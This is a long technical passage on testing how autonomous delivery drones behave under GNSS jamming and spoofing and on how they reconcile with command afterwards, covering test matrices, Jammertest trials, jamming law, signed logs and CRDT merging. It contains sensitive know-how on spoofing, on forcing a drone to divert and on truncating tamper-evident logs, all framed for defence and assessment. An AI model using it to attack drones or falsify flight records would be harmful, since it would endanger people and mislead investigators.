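Making the fallback harder to trigger works better. A jammer with a range of 1 km can affect at most 2 km of the route, which the drone crosses in 100 seconds. Its position uncertainty would grow by only 20 metres in that time if it navigated by visual tracking, so it would fly on. The thief would have to keep GNSS jammed for about 15 km to force a diversion through position uncertainty alone. The objection is much stronger against a drone that lands as soon as it loses both signals.

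The list won't stay secret if the operator never changes it. Someone who forces one diversion can watch where the drone lands and wait there next time, so the operator should replace that field after any diversion it can't explain.

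## Testing the transitions before use

The medical drone's fallback order is a prediction of how its software will behave in situations that rarely occur on ordinary flights. An operator could fly the route for months without losing GNSS, the command link and the camera view within the same few minutes, so testers have to cause these losses on purpose. They should concentrate on the moments when one condition changes to another, because that is when timers start, position estimates jump and one program takes over from another.

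### Properties that can fail

A useful test starts from a statement that an observation could contradict. "The drone eventually lands" needs a deadline to be testable, because without one the drone could still land after the tester stops watching.

| Intention | Property to test |
|---|---|
| Don't deliver on an expired permission | From 10:35:01 on the tester's clock, the box stays locked and the drone flies only towards a listed fallback site |
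| Come down soon if lost | The drone is on the ground within 70 seconds of losing both GNSS and the camera view |
| Stay in the corridor | An independent tracker never places the drone more than 500 m from the centreline |
| Don't switch back and forth | After turning towards a field, the drone resumes the delivery only on a signed instruction |
| Don't let a stranger extend the flight | An unsigned or replayed message never restarts the 20-minute count |

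Writing properties this precisely can expose conflicts before a flight. "Reach a safe state within 60 seconds of losing both signals" suits a survey robot that only has to stop. For the medical drone, it contradicts the envelope, which allows up to 20 minutes of flight by camera without GNSS or a link. The 60 seconds should start only once the camera has also failed. Even then, the drone would miss the deadline, because it may fly on inertial sensors for 30 seconds and then needs 40 seconds to descend from 120 metres. The operator can shorten the inertial timer to 15 seconds or accept the 70-second limit used in the table.

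Testing "no task action after expiry" needs similar care. The hospital is also the first fallback site for a drone that is nearly there, so the drone may fly the same path whether or not it follows the rule. The tester has to check the recorded mode and the lock on the box, and needs a separate clock because some of the tests will attack the drone's clock.

Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. Gomez and colleagues used it to write rules for their self-driving car's position monitor, and a program evaluated the rules during each drive. An operator can use the same formula to judge a test and to raise an alarm in service.

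### A matrix of 36 conditions

The drone's situation depends on navigation, the link and the envelope. Four navigation conditions, three link conditions and three envelope conditions give 36 combinations. From each one, navigation can change in three ways, the link in two and the envelope in two, so there are 36 × 7 = 252 ordered transitions in which only one factor changes.

| Factor | Conditions | Transitions |
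|---|---|---|
| Navigation | GNSS reliable; GNSS jammed but camera working; GNSS spoofed; no usable position source | 108 |
| Command link | Working; intermittent; lost | 72 |
| Envelope | Valid; expired; time in doubt after a restart | 72 |

Testing should start with the 60 transitions in which the link stays lost throughout, because nobody can correct a mistake during them. The most urgent is the loss of the camera when GNSS has already gone, which leaves the drone only seconds to act. The start of spoofing comes next, because the drone may not detect it, followed by expiry in flight.

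Eight of the 60 transitions should never happen. A drone without a link can't receive a signed renewal or time anchor, so its envelope can't properly change from expired or doubtful to valid. Testers should try to force that change, for example by spoofing an earlier GNSS time.

Regaining a signal deserves as much attention as losing one, and the right response depends on whether the drone has already begun to divert. The matrix describes only the drone's surroundings, so testers have to repeat many transitions from different flight modes.

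According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, most commercial drones respond to the loss of GPS with one fixed action, either hovering or returning home. These drones have little logic for switching modes to test. Camera navigation, timers and a list of landing sites make a drone more capable under jamming, but also give it many more ways to fail.

Testing one change at a time is not enough, because a single jammer often blocks GNSS and the link together. Including transitions that change two or three factors at once raises the total from 252 to 1,260. The software may also detect simultaneous losses at different times. In the earlier timeline, the drone stopped using GNSS after two seconds and declared the link lost after five. In the three seconds between, a rule such as "if GNSS fails, ask the operator" would send a request that nobody receives.

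Testers should therefore vary the order of the losses and the gap between them. With 20 different gaps for each multiple change, the matrix needs about 20,400 runs. At two minutes each, they would take 28 days on one computer or a day on 28 computers. Testers can do this in simulation but not on a range, so each kind of test has to cover a different part of the problem.

### Checking the mode logic

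A model checker explores every sequence of events that a simplified model of the software allows. The medical drone's model might combine the 36 conditions with eight flight modes and a 60-step timer, which makes 17,280 combinations, few enough for a laptop to search them all.

When a property fails, the checker lists the events that led to the failure. Suppose the drone finds no marker at the field at kilometre 15, and its permission expires as it turns away. If the expiry rule restarts the fallback list from the top, the drone will return to the field it has just rejected. A test pilot would find this error only by luck, but an exhaustive search will find it if the model includes both rules.

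The result depends on how faithfully the model represents the real system. Engineers can prove that the drone always ignores GNSS after an event called "spoofing detected", but the slow drift described earlier never triggers that event. The checker also can't verify that a camera will work at dusk, or that programmers turned the model into code correctly.

### Injecting faults in simulation

Simulation runs the actual software in a virtual environment, where testers can break one component at a chosen moment. Gomez and colleagues tested their position monitor in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. They varied the map, the location on Earth, the weather, the route and the fault, and used a formal model to generate combinations systematically. Each of the 360 drives had one fault. Either the GNSS receiver could use only a limited number of satellites, or one or both cameras went black or froze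 on an old image.

They compared the monitor against fixed weights and against each source alone. The table gives the root-mean-square position error for a drive, an average that counts large errors more heavily.

| Configuration | Median drive | Mean of all drives | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with adjustable weights | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
| Fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
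| GNSS alone | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras alone | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |

Compared with fixed weights, the monitor improved the typical drive only slightly but reduced the worst error by almost seven-eighths, which matters more for a vehicle that must not cross a boundary. But when Gomez and colleagues took the median error within each drive, the worst drive reached 75 metres with the monitor and 23 with fixed weights. Cameras alone also tracked short movements more accurately in a typical drive.

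Simulation also showed that, contrary to the team's assumption, the receiver's protection level (its bound on its own error) was too pessimistic at first. The team therefore used the trend in the protection level until the value settled.

There are good reasons not to use the table to predict performance on real roads. The team tuned the monitor's settings on some of the scenarios it used for testing, which probably makes the results look better. No drive combined a receiver fault with a camera fault, so both could be lost together only by coincidence, such as if a camera failed in a tunnel. Some faults removed satellites, which resembles jamming, but none gave the receiver a false position. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation used only simulation and a limited set of faults.

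The scoring also needs care. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026) simulated a drone that takes off vertically and flies to its destination without GNSS. The simulator withheld the drone's true position from the navigation software and used it only to measure the software's error. Otherwise, the software could have scored well by using the true position. Amiri also warns that a low average error doesn't establish that the aircraft reached its destination. A drone could stay within 10 metres of its route for 29 km and still land in the hospital car park instead of at its destination.

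### Real hardware with artificial signals

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer, receiver and secure element sit on a bench while a simulator supplies their inputs. A signal generator can feed false GNSS signals to the receiver through a cable. With proper shielding, almost none of the signal escapes, so testers can spoof the receiver without disturbing others.

Bench testing runs in real time, so it reveals timing problems that simulation can hide. In the CARLA tests, the simulator waited for the software at every 0.2-second step. This makes runs repeatable, but it also prevents a slow calculation from making the car react late. On a bench, testers can overload the processor, fill the log or interrupt the power for half a second, then check whether the drone still treats its permission as expired after the restart. Heavy network traffic can also delay a decision, as it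 did in the earlier attestation experiment.

A bench can also reproduce how a receiver behaves as jamming begins. A real receiver may lose a few satellites, produce several bad positions and recover briefly before it fails, whereas software that discards GNSS data cuts off all positions at once.

The bench still leaves out wind, vibration, reflections and interference from the drone's own motors. Because its cable bypasses the antenna, the bench can't show whether the airframe shields the receiver from a jammer below or exposes it. Norwegian officials who organise live trials write in *Jammertest* (2026) that a laboratory can be too clean, or too small to fly a helicopter in, and that many companies don't know how to generate realistic interference.

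### Live interference at Jammertest

Jammertest takes place every September around the village of Bleik, on the Norwegian island of Andøya. Mountains to the east shield the mainland, and the nearest land to the west is the island of Jan Mayen, about 1,000 km away. Public agencies ran a pilot in 2021 and expanded it to a full week in 2022. The 2025 event brought together 360 people from 120 organisations, according to the European Space Agency article *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*. They tested road vehicles, drones, aircraft and ships.

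The organisers use four sites. One has a high-power jammer and equipment for precise spoofing, and another has small jammers of the kind sold online. At a third, vehicles drive in convoy with a jammer inside or near them. At the fourth, the local airport, helicopters, aeroplanes and fixed-wing drones fly instrument approaches under jamming. An FM radio station announces when each transmission starts and stops, and participants later receive a log to match with their own recordings.

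That log is hard to obtain elsewhere. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) attributes the shortage of field data to laws against transmitting in GNSS bands, and notes that Jammertest places no restrictions on publishing results. In real incidents, investigators seldom know the position, power and waveform of every transmitter, so *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit* (2026) relies on the trial's exact records.

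Recent results are mixed. At the 2026 event, simple receivers were "constantly fooled", according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, and maps placed users in lakes or out at sea. On 16 September, receivers also calculated their position for the first time from a new encrypted Galileo signal, which five satellites broadcast for two hours. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* describes the signal as a way to verify the measured distance to each satellite. An existing service authenticates the data the satellites send. Used together, the two services should let receivers reject many false signals, but the new one still has to pass validation in 2027.

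Some attacks take longer than a delivery flight. TechSpot reports that in 2024 the organisers raised the power of a spoofing signal over about 40 minutes. The test site's displayed position moved into the Norwegian Sea. A clock set by GNSS also drifted from a reference clock that received its time by optical fibre from outside the test area. A 25-minute test would have ended before that attack did, so an operator planning longer journeys needs longer trials.

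Results from one place can transfer poorly to another. In *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026) used data from the 2025 event to train software to identify the type of interference. Software trained in the main area correctly identified 99.56% of test samples there but only 37.19% in the area for small jammers. Software trained in the small-jammer area identified 97.08% there and 14.65% in the main area. With an array of four antenna elements, accuracy fell from 99.53% in the main area to 17.01% in the other.

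Differences between the jammers in the two areas probably caused part of the drop, because several signal types appeared in only one area and software can't identify a type missing from its training data. Training on both areas restored accuracy to 99.48% and 97.08%. That is encouraging for known jammers, but a drone may encounter one that nobody has recorded.

Kriezis and colleagues tested their interference detector more fairly by setting its thresholds using only data from Stanford and then evaluating it on recordings from Norway. Both sites used the same receiver and antenna models, so the basic alarm's success may not extend to other equipment.

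A live trial includes the real antenna and real radio propagation, but offers few repetitions. Jammertest's transmissions target GNSS, so a team that wants to test losing both navigation and communications has to cut its own command link. The organisers don't collect information about participants' vulnerabilities, and companies decide what to publish, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for the whole event.

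### Legal limits on jamming

Most countries allow ground transmissions in GNSS bands only in special circumstances, mainly for military exercises. EUROCONTROL (2023), the European air traffic organisation, has guidelines on how civil and military bodies should arrange such tests. RNTF's *DoD Exercises Increasingly Jamming GPS, Interfering w/ Air Traffic* explains that American forces use the call "stop buzzer" to end GPS jamming at once for safety reasons. A private range needs an equivalent that works while the jammer is on.

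In the United States, Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids wilful interference with authorised radio communications. On 2 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) clarified when a private tester may jam a drone's control link. FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026) sets three conditions:

1. The test must concern counter-drone equipment, or a drone's immunity to it, for use by federal, state, local, tribal or territorial authorities.
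2. The same organisation must control both the jammer and the equipment it jams.
3. The test must not cause harmful interference to any other authorised station.

The tester also needs an experimental authorisation and must comply with its terms. The FCC reasons that interference means unwanted energy, so energy that an organisation directs at its own stations doesn't count as interference. It suggests using frequencies that currently have no licensee, such as certain blocks in Arkansas and Ohio. Those frequencies won't help test a drone whose radio can't tune to them.

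The ruling expressly excludes GNSS jamming, so an American company can't use it to test the loss of both signals with live jamming. The company could jam the control link outdoors under an authorisation and make the drone's software ignore GNSS, but this wouldn't reproduce the receiver's erratic behaviour as jamming begins. A company testing delivery drones for private customers may not qualify at all, because of the condition about government use. Federal agencies have more freedom. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026), issued the same day, says that the prohibition doesn't apply to the government's own testing.

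CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, challenged the ruling on 3 August. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that a federal appeals court has read the ban on interfering with "any" communications to include one's own. CTIA also says that the ruling departs from the FCC's earlier interpretation of jamming, and asks the FCC to withdraw or clarify it. The FCC set a 29 September deadline for final replies. The ruling took effect on release, but a company that builds a test programme on it risks a later reversal.

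CTIA's practical concern is that jamming spreads beyond the test site. In November it told the FCC that a trial at a South Carolina prison had shown interference with lawful communications inside and outside prisons (Keith, 2026, *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC's Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules*). CTIA represents companies that would bear the disruption, but the concern is reasonable because a jammer mounted on a drone at 100 metres has a clear line of sight to a wide area.

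### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a drone handles 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 5%. For n trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A record of 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1%, but no stronger claim. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A team that ran 50 trials a day for five days at each annual Jammertest would need 120 years to complete them.

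The operator in the earlier example made ten flights a day and lost contact on one in 50, or about 73 times a year. A failure rate of 1% would mean a failure about every 16 months, while a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one about every 137 years.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and getting it back below 1% would take about 475 trials in total, with no second failure. Engineers who repair the fault can't simply delete the failure from the count, because the repaired software differs from the version they tested.

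The 300 trials also support a claim only about the mix of conditions they sampled. If testers spread them over the 252 transitions, most transitions get one trial each. To claim 1% for each transition separately, testers would need 75,600 clean trials.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Repeating a simulation with the same starting values may produce the same run 300 times, which counts as one trial. Varying the wind randomly helps, but every run still uses the same camera model. If that model doesn't include lens fogging, more runs won't show how the system behaves when the lens fogs.

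Results from live trials can be correlated too. Suppose the 300 flights took place on ten days, 30 a day, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1 because the flights share weather and equipment. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, which leaves about 77 effective trials and an upper limit of roughly 4%. Many samples from one place also don't replace samples from several, as the jammer classifier's very poor results in a new area showed.

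A failure rate is an average over conditions, but an attacker can choose the worst one. Suppose that one spoofing pattern in 1,000 defeats the drone. Testers who run 300 random trials have only a 26% chance of meeting it. An attacker who discovers the pattern can defeat the drone with it every time, even though the drone's average failure rate is only 0.1%.

To test defences against attackers, testers should search for failures instead of sampling typical conditions. They can vary the drift speed of a spoofed position from 0.05 to 5 metres per second, look for the speed that carries the drone farthest before an alarm, and then test more closely around it. A finding such as "the monitor kept the drone inside the corridor at every drift speed we tried" is more informative about deliberate spoofing than a percentage from random trials.

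### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor, who might work for an aviation authority, an insurer or the hospital, should first request the list of properties, with evidence that the operator wrote the pass criteria before running the tests. Without that evidence, a drone that took 85 seconds to land could pass because someone raised the limit to 90 afterwards.

The operator should also produce the whole matrix, showing how it tested each transition and which ones it left untested. Gaps are acceptable if the operator can justify them or forbids flights where those transitions could occur. The assessor should worry more about a report that lists only successes than about one that lists a dozen failures and their repairs, because demanding tests nearly always reveal faults.

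For each important result, the assessor needs the raw logs, the software version, the hardware and an independent record of position and time. The drone's own log can't be used to prove that it stayed in the corridor, because a spoofed drone may record that it did even when it strayed. The operator should say which data it used for tuning and which it kept for the final test, and how many different days, places and airframes the trials covered.

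Some tests are also worth choosing on the spot. The assessor could draw 20 transitions at random, then ask someone who didn't build the system to devise the ten worst cases they can. Some should include damaged or expired envelopes, as India's certification tests did with permission files. A team that prepared only for its own demonstration will find these tests much harder than the demonstration.

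### When an update calls for new tests

Even a small update can invalidate a test result. Lengthening one timer from 5 seconds to 8 changes the order in which the drone detects two losses, so the operator should repeat the model check and the full set of simulations. Both run automatically and need few resources. A change to the processor, receiver firmware or operating system also calls for bench tests, because it may affect timing. A new antenna or airframe calls for another round of range tests.

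An updated neural network needs especially careful testing because it may be more accurate on average than the old one and still fail over a wheat field that the old one handled well. The operator should test it on recorded flights not used in its training, and then in the air, including in the season and lighting in which it will be used. Once the network has been tuned against the same recordings a few times, they are no longer an independent test and the operator needs new ones.

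If only the route planner changes, a separate run-time monitor can reduce the retesting needed, provided that earlier tests covered any command a faulty planner might send. Testers still have to check that the new planner doesn't delay the monitor or trigger it so often that the drone repeatedly lands in fields. They can't use this shortcut if the monitor or the fallback controller changes, because the safety case for every planner depends on both.

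Security improvements need testing too. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can degrade Galileo's existing message authentication. A drone that gains this feature may therefore have a GNSS position that it can't authenticate. Adding this condition to the four existing navigation conditions expands the matrix to 45 combinations and 360 single-factor transitions.

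After a repair, the system should be tested again against the attack that exposed the fault. The organisers of Jammertest repeat the event every year partly so that participants can do this, and in 2026 ESA returned with upgraded versions of the monitoring stations it had first field-tested there in 2025. Test results can also become obsolete when conditions outside the drone change, for example when a new type of jammer appears or snow hides the features its camera follows.

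The envelope names the approved software version, which makes retesting simple to enforce. The flight manager can refuse to sign for a new version until its tests are complete, and a drone updated before then will stay on the ground.

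## Reconnecting and reconciling with command

When contact returns after jamming, the vehicle and its operator have different records. The vehicle has logged its route, its remaining charge and anything it has delivered or damaged, while the operator has recorded changes such as a closed landing site, a cancelled order or a second vehicle sent to do the same job. An order given before they exchange these records may be based on outdated information, so they need a fixed procedure for reconnecting.

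### Eight steps in order

1. The vehicle and the station prove their identities to each other.
2. The vehicle obtains a signed time.
3. The station delivers every revocation issued since the last contact.
4. Both sides discard queued commands, unless a person reconfirms them.
5. The vehicle reports its present state.
6. The vehicle uploads its log.
7. The operator compares the log with other records.
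8. The issuer signs new authority if the mission is to go on.

Identification comes first because otherwise the drone could report its position to a thief. According to Lamprecht, DroneUp's aircraft check in over a connection in which each side verifies the other's certificate. The vehicle needs to know the time to check whether a certificate has expired, but it needs an authenticated server to get the time. On a short flight, the protected timer is accurate enough for this check. After a restart that clears the timer, the vehicle can accept a time signed with a long-lived key it already trusts, then check the station's certificate again.

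The vehicle should log the difference between the signed time and its own clock and leave earlier entries unchanged. Investigators can then use that difference to correct the earlier timestamps.

Revocations come before other orders, much as in the Portuguese Army's design, because the station may itself have lost its authority during the outage.

The drone sends its state report before its log because the report is much smaller. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a robot event log with about 634 bytes per record. At one record a second, a 25-minute flight would produce about 950 kilobytes, which would take two and a half minutes to send at 50 kilobits per second. The state report, which gives the drone's position, charge, flight mode and completed tasks, fits in a few hundred bytes.

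In DroneUp's draft, an aircraft passes from "flying" to "reconciled" before it is ready for another authorisation. But the draft also lets operators load several capsules for back-to-back flights without a connection, so a second flight could begin before anyone has examined the first. An operator could reduce this risk by allowing the second flight only if the aircraft logged no breach during the first.

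### Why a restored link should not restart the mission

Suppose the medical drone diverts to the field at kilometre 15, lands at 10:16 and regains contact at 10:20. Its permission to deliver lasts until 10:35, and the remaining 15 km would take 12.5 minutes, so it could still arrive in time. But the radio signal alone doesn't show whether the area around the drone is clear or the hospital's pad is still open. If the drone took off as soon as the link returned, its rotors could injure a farmer who had walked over to look at it, and the hospital might have closed its pad.

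Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, argues that software agents should work out their authority afresh at the moment of each act. The agent executes the act if the conditions hold, denies it if they don't, and halts if it lacks the information to decide. After a halt, it looks for the missing information and tries again. Fernandez proves that a system that never rechecks its authority will eventually act on invalid authority if conditions keep changing.

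A jammed drone can follow this rule only in part. It can check its own position and charge, but for facts such as an airspace closure it has to rely on the issuer's earlier judgement until the envelope expires. Once contact returns, it can check those facts too, so there is little reason to keep relying on the old judgement. A drone still flying within a valid envelope can continue while it works through the eight steps, since stopping in the air may be more dangerous. If it has landed, it should wait for a signed instruction, as it does during a diversion.

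### Queued commands and version numbers

Operators who lose contact often keep sending commands, which a network may store and deliver late. The flight manager might order the medical drone back to the depot at 10:12, when it is 14.4 km away. If the command arrives at 10:24, the drone is 1.2 km from the hospital and 28.8 km from the depot. Even an old "land now" command can be dangerous, because the drone may have been over a field when the command was sent but be over a road when it arrives. A late revocation is safer because it only removes permission, and the drone still chooses a landing site based on its current position.

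Version numbers help identify stale commands. In an example from Shajari, a trading program gets an order approved under authority version 41 and queues it. New evidence then lowers the program's trading limit, and the version rises to 42. The gateway that submits orders rejects the queued order, which now needs complete approval under version 42. The check has to happen at the point where the action takes effect, because a check made when the order joined the queue would have let it through.

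The drone's operator can number each version of the drone's authority in the same way and put the current number in every signed heartbeat. If the drone holds version 7 and receives a heartbeat with version 8, its authority is out of date, even if the revocation was lost. Without the number, an attacker could block the revocation but let heartbeats through, and each heartbeat would restart the 20-minute limit on time without contact.

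The operator should also treat a revocation as pending until the drone acknowledges it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that analyses of software agents underestimate the damage from stale authority when they treat revocation as instantaneous. It recommends limiting the number of operations an agent may perform on stale authority, because a fast agent can do much harm even within a short time limit. The medical drone's envelope limits both time and operations, since it expires at a set time and allows only one delivery. The limit on operations would matter more for a vehicle that sprays crops or carries several weapons.

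### Intermittent links and false stations

A link may return for only a few seconds at a time. In a simulation described below, drones with short-range radios met about 15 times per mission, and the median contact lasted 12 seconds. At 50 kilobits per second, a 12-second contact is long enough to send the identity check, the revocations and a state report, but only about a twelfth of the medical drone's log. The station should acknowledge the last log entry it received so the next upload can start from there.

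The drone should act on messages that reduce its authority as soon as it has verified them, however brief the contact. It should act on messages that extend its authority only once the whole sequence is complete and, as with the mode thresholds, the link has been stable for, say, 30 seconds.

A false station without valid keys can't pass the identity check. It could relay messages between the drone and the real station and drop some of them, but the version number in the heartbeat would reveal a missing revocation. A stolen genuine station is more dangerous, because the drone may be unable to learn of the theft. The operator can limit the damage by requiring the issuer's signature on any new envelope and keeping the issuer's key off the station. The thief could still land the drone at a listed field and take its cargo, but couldn't send it to a new destination.

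### What a signed log can prove

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. Li calculates the fingerprint of entry number i as follows:

hash(i) = SHA-256(format version, i, hash(i − 1), entry i)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 600 after the flight, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 601. Li tested the method on 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid robot. It detected all 412 deliberate alterations and used only 1.72% more storage than an ordinary log.

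The prototype is slow at writing because it checks the entire chain before adding each entry. It took 52 seconds to add 500 entries on a fast processor. The work grows with the square of the number of entries, so 1,500 would take nearly eight minutes. A drone should instead keep the last hash in its secure element and calculate only the next one. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a much faster system, which handles more than 130,000 entries a second and uses less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. The system arranges the hashes in a tree, so an operator can prove that one entry belongs to the log without releasing the rest. For 1,500 entries, such a proof needs about 11 hashes, or 352 bytes.

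A hash chain alone doesn't show who wrote it. As Li notes, an attacker who can replace the whole log can calculate a new, consistent chain. A signature from the secure element prevents this unless the attacker controls the chip. Deleting the end of a log is easier because the remaining entries still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains of its own audit log. If a drone hit a shed at 10:27, someone could delete everything after 10:26 and the rest would pass every check. An investigator therefore needs the final hash and the number of entries from another source. The drone could broadcast them every minute, or give them to the hospital when it lands.

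The operator may be a party to the dispute, so it shouldn't hold the only copy of that information. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this objection to Amazon's log service, which protects cloud records only if everyone trusts Amazon.

None of these measures ensures that the entries are accurate, since a spoofed drone still signs its false position. The log is more useful if it also contains the camera's position estimate and the receiver's signal measurements, because investigators can check the recorded position against them.

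A log can also omit events. The envelope requires an entry every second, so a ten-second gap is visible, but altered software could fill the gap with routine entries. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates integrity (nobody changed the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). Testing completeness requires a record that the agent doesn't write. In a constructed example, a firm says that a person approves every email its software agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent logs a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server that grants permissions has no matching approval. That email contradicts the firm's claim, even though nobody changed the agent's log.

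### DroneUp's checks and records of each rule

After a disconnected flight, DroneUp's aircraft passes its signed log to the operator's ground system, which forwards it to the company's server. The server returns a receipt with any warnings. The table lists the warnings in Lamprecht's draft and adds a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Check | What triggers a warning | Possible innocent explanation |
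|---|---|---|
| Replay | Someone used a capsule outside its time window or for too many flights | An emergency landing ran past the end of the window |
| Duplicate identifier | Two police devices reported one aircraft identifier in places that don't overlap | One device had the wrong position |
| Broken seal | A signature no longer validates | The operator revoked the certificate after the flight |
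| Mismatched position | The log disagrees with other sensors | Spoofing misled the aircraft |
| False time | Reported times disagree with counters, GNSS history or other sources | Spoofing changed the GNSS time |

Jamming and spoofing could cause several of these warnings even if the aircraft hasn't been compromised. Lamprecht sensibly doesn't treat a warning as automatic proof of compromise, and the aircraft's identity remains trusted. The draft doesn't say how large a mismatch must be to trigger a warning. A fair tolerance would include the errors in both measurements. If the drone logged an uncertainty of 150 metres and a radar is accurate to 50 metres, a difference of 180 metres is unremarkable, but one of 600 metres needs an explanation.

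The check for broken seals should also distinguish tampering from later revocation of a certificate. If an operator revokes a certificate on Tuesday because someone stole the drone that morning, Monday's log may still be sound. Investigators can establish this only if another party received the log's final hash on Monday.

The position check depends on comparison with other sensors, which may be hard to find over farmland. A hospital camera can confirm the landing but not the route flown over the previous 30 km.

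A flight log shows where the drone went, but a reviewer also needs to know why its software permitted each act. In the search-and-rescue exercise that Blycha and colleagues describe, the drone reports its decisions rule by rule when it reconnects. For the medical drone, one record might read "corridor rule passed; 310 m to edge; uncertainty 90 m; reaction margin 100 m." A reviewer can repeat that calculation and compare the 90 metres of uncertainty with the accuracy the sensors could actually achieve.

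Each record should name the version of the envelope in force at the time. Blycha and colleagues want their system to judge an act by the law in force when it occurred. A reviewer should likewise judge the drone's actions by the limits it held then, even if the issuer has since tightened them. Ordinary software traces can omit this information. Sharma and Shah (2026) warn in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a trace may contain every call an agent made without showing whose delegated authority it acted under.

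Recording every rule every second would make the log much larger. Fernandez allows sampling as long as the system records every halt and every change between acting and halting. A drone could do the same and also keep full records for landings and deliveries.

### When command has reassigned a finished task

Suppose the medical drone loses contact at 10:11. At 10:15 the flight manager cancels its delivery and sends a van with a second box. The drone, which never receives the cancellation, delivers at 10:25. The task is now listed as assigned to the van in command's record but as complete in the drone's.

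The operator should keep both records and recall the van, because one record accurately describes an assignment and the other a physical event. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) requires tasks to have defined checkpoints from which another robot can resume. A delivery might have three: box at the depot, box in the air and box handed over. If the box is still at the depot, the van can take it. If the box is in the air, the van needs another one, and the manager has to accept that two may arrive.

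The cancellation came ten minutes before the delivery, so an investigator who looked only at the times might think the drone ignored an order. A vector clock records which events each side could have known about. Each side keeps a count of its own events and the latest count it has received from the other. Suppose that at the last contact both hold (4, 6), meaning four events at command and six on the drone.

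- Command cancels the delivery and now holds (5, 6).
- The drone delivers the box and now holds (4, 7).

Command's first number is higher and the drone's second number is higher, so the events are concurrent, meaning that neither could have influenced the other. If the cancellation had reached the drone first, the drone would have taken the higher of each pair of numbers and added one to its own number for the receipt, giving (5, 7). Delivery would then have made it (5, 8). Neither number is lower than in (5, 6), which would show that the drone had received the cancellation before it delivered.

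Vector clocks assume honest participants. Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, warns that a dishonest participant can send different events under the same number, and recommends identifying each event by a hash that covers the events before it. These hashes still don't expose a participant that receives a message and pretends it didn't, because its record looks the same as that of an honest participant with a bad connection.

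### Records that can merge automatically

Under the CAP theorem, a basic result in distributed computing, a system can't guarantee both that every part keeps responding and that all parts agree when its network splits. A fleet that keeps working under jamming therefore has to accept some disagreement and resolve it later.

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) do this automatically for some kinds of data. The merged result must be the same whatever order the updates arrive in, however they are grouped, and even if some arrive twice. *ConflictSync* (2025) gives the simple example of a set that only allows additions. Suppose that two drones separate and record these obstacles:

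- Drone A: crane at km 8, fallen tree at km 21
- Drone B: crane at km 8, flooded field at km 25

Merging the sets gives three obstacles, whichever drone sends first. Sending a set again changes nothing, which is useful on an unreliable link.

A single version number can't replace this comparison. If drone A has completed tasks 1 and 2 while drone B has completed tasks 3 and 4, each might call its list version 2. Comparing only the numbers would make the lists appear identical. For this reason, *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) merges the contents of the lists and uses the number only to signal a change. Authority versions avoid the problem if only one issuer can create them.

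Vehicles that meet rarely should send their whole state. Sending every individual operation creates too much traffic in such networks, according to *Relay-Based Synchronization of Replicated Data Types in Opportunistic Networks* (2026). *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (2026) uses conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) because the links between satellites will sometimes fail.

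Merging becomes harder when facts can change. If someone removes the crane, an add-only set keeps its record forever. A common alternative keeps only the latest update, but then a wrong clock can make old information replace new. This method can also erase a correction. *MELD* (2026), a design for sharing knowledge between software agents, raises this problem for cases where one agent has overruled another's claim.

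Dividing ownership of the data prevents many conflicts. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system in which both the operator and the robot can edit a shared plan, and the latest edit replaces earlier ones, but only the robot can update its own status. Similarly, only the medical drone should write its battery level, and only the issuer should write the drone's permissions.

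Automatic merging can also break a rule that each side obeyed on its own. *A Datalog Framework for Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types* (2026) explains that a condition may be true when each user checks it but false once the system combines their updates. For example, two separated groups of drones might each reserve the same landing pad, which has room for one drone. The merged list would contain both reservations, and two drones would arrive.

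Irreversible acts are harder to reconcile. If two crop-spraying drones lose contact and both treat field 12, a merged list may show only that field 12 has been sprayed, which looks consistent but hides the double dose. Each act therefore needs its own entry, and a person has to decide what to do about the duplicate. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) criticises CRDTs because users can't see or supervise how they resolve conflicts. That is tolerable for a list of fallen trees, but not for a record used to decide whether to apply more pesticide.

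### Competing claims to command

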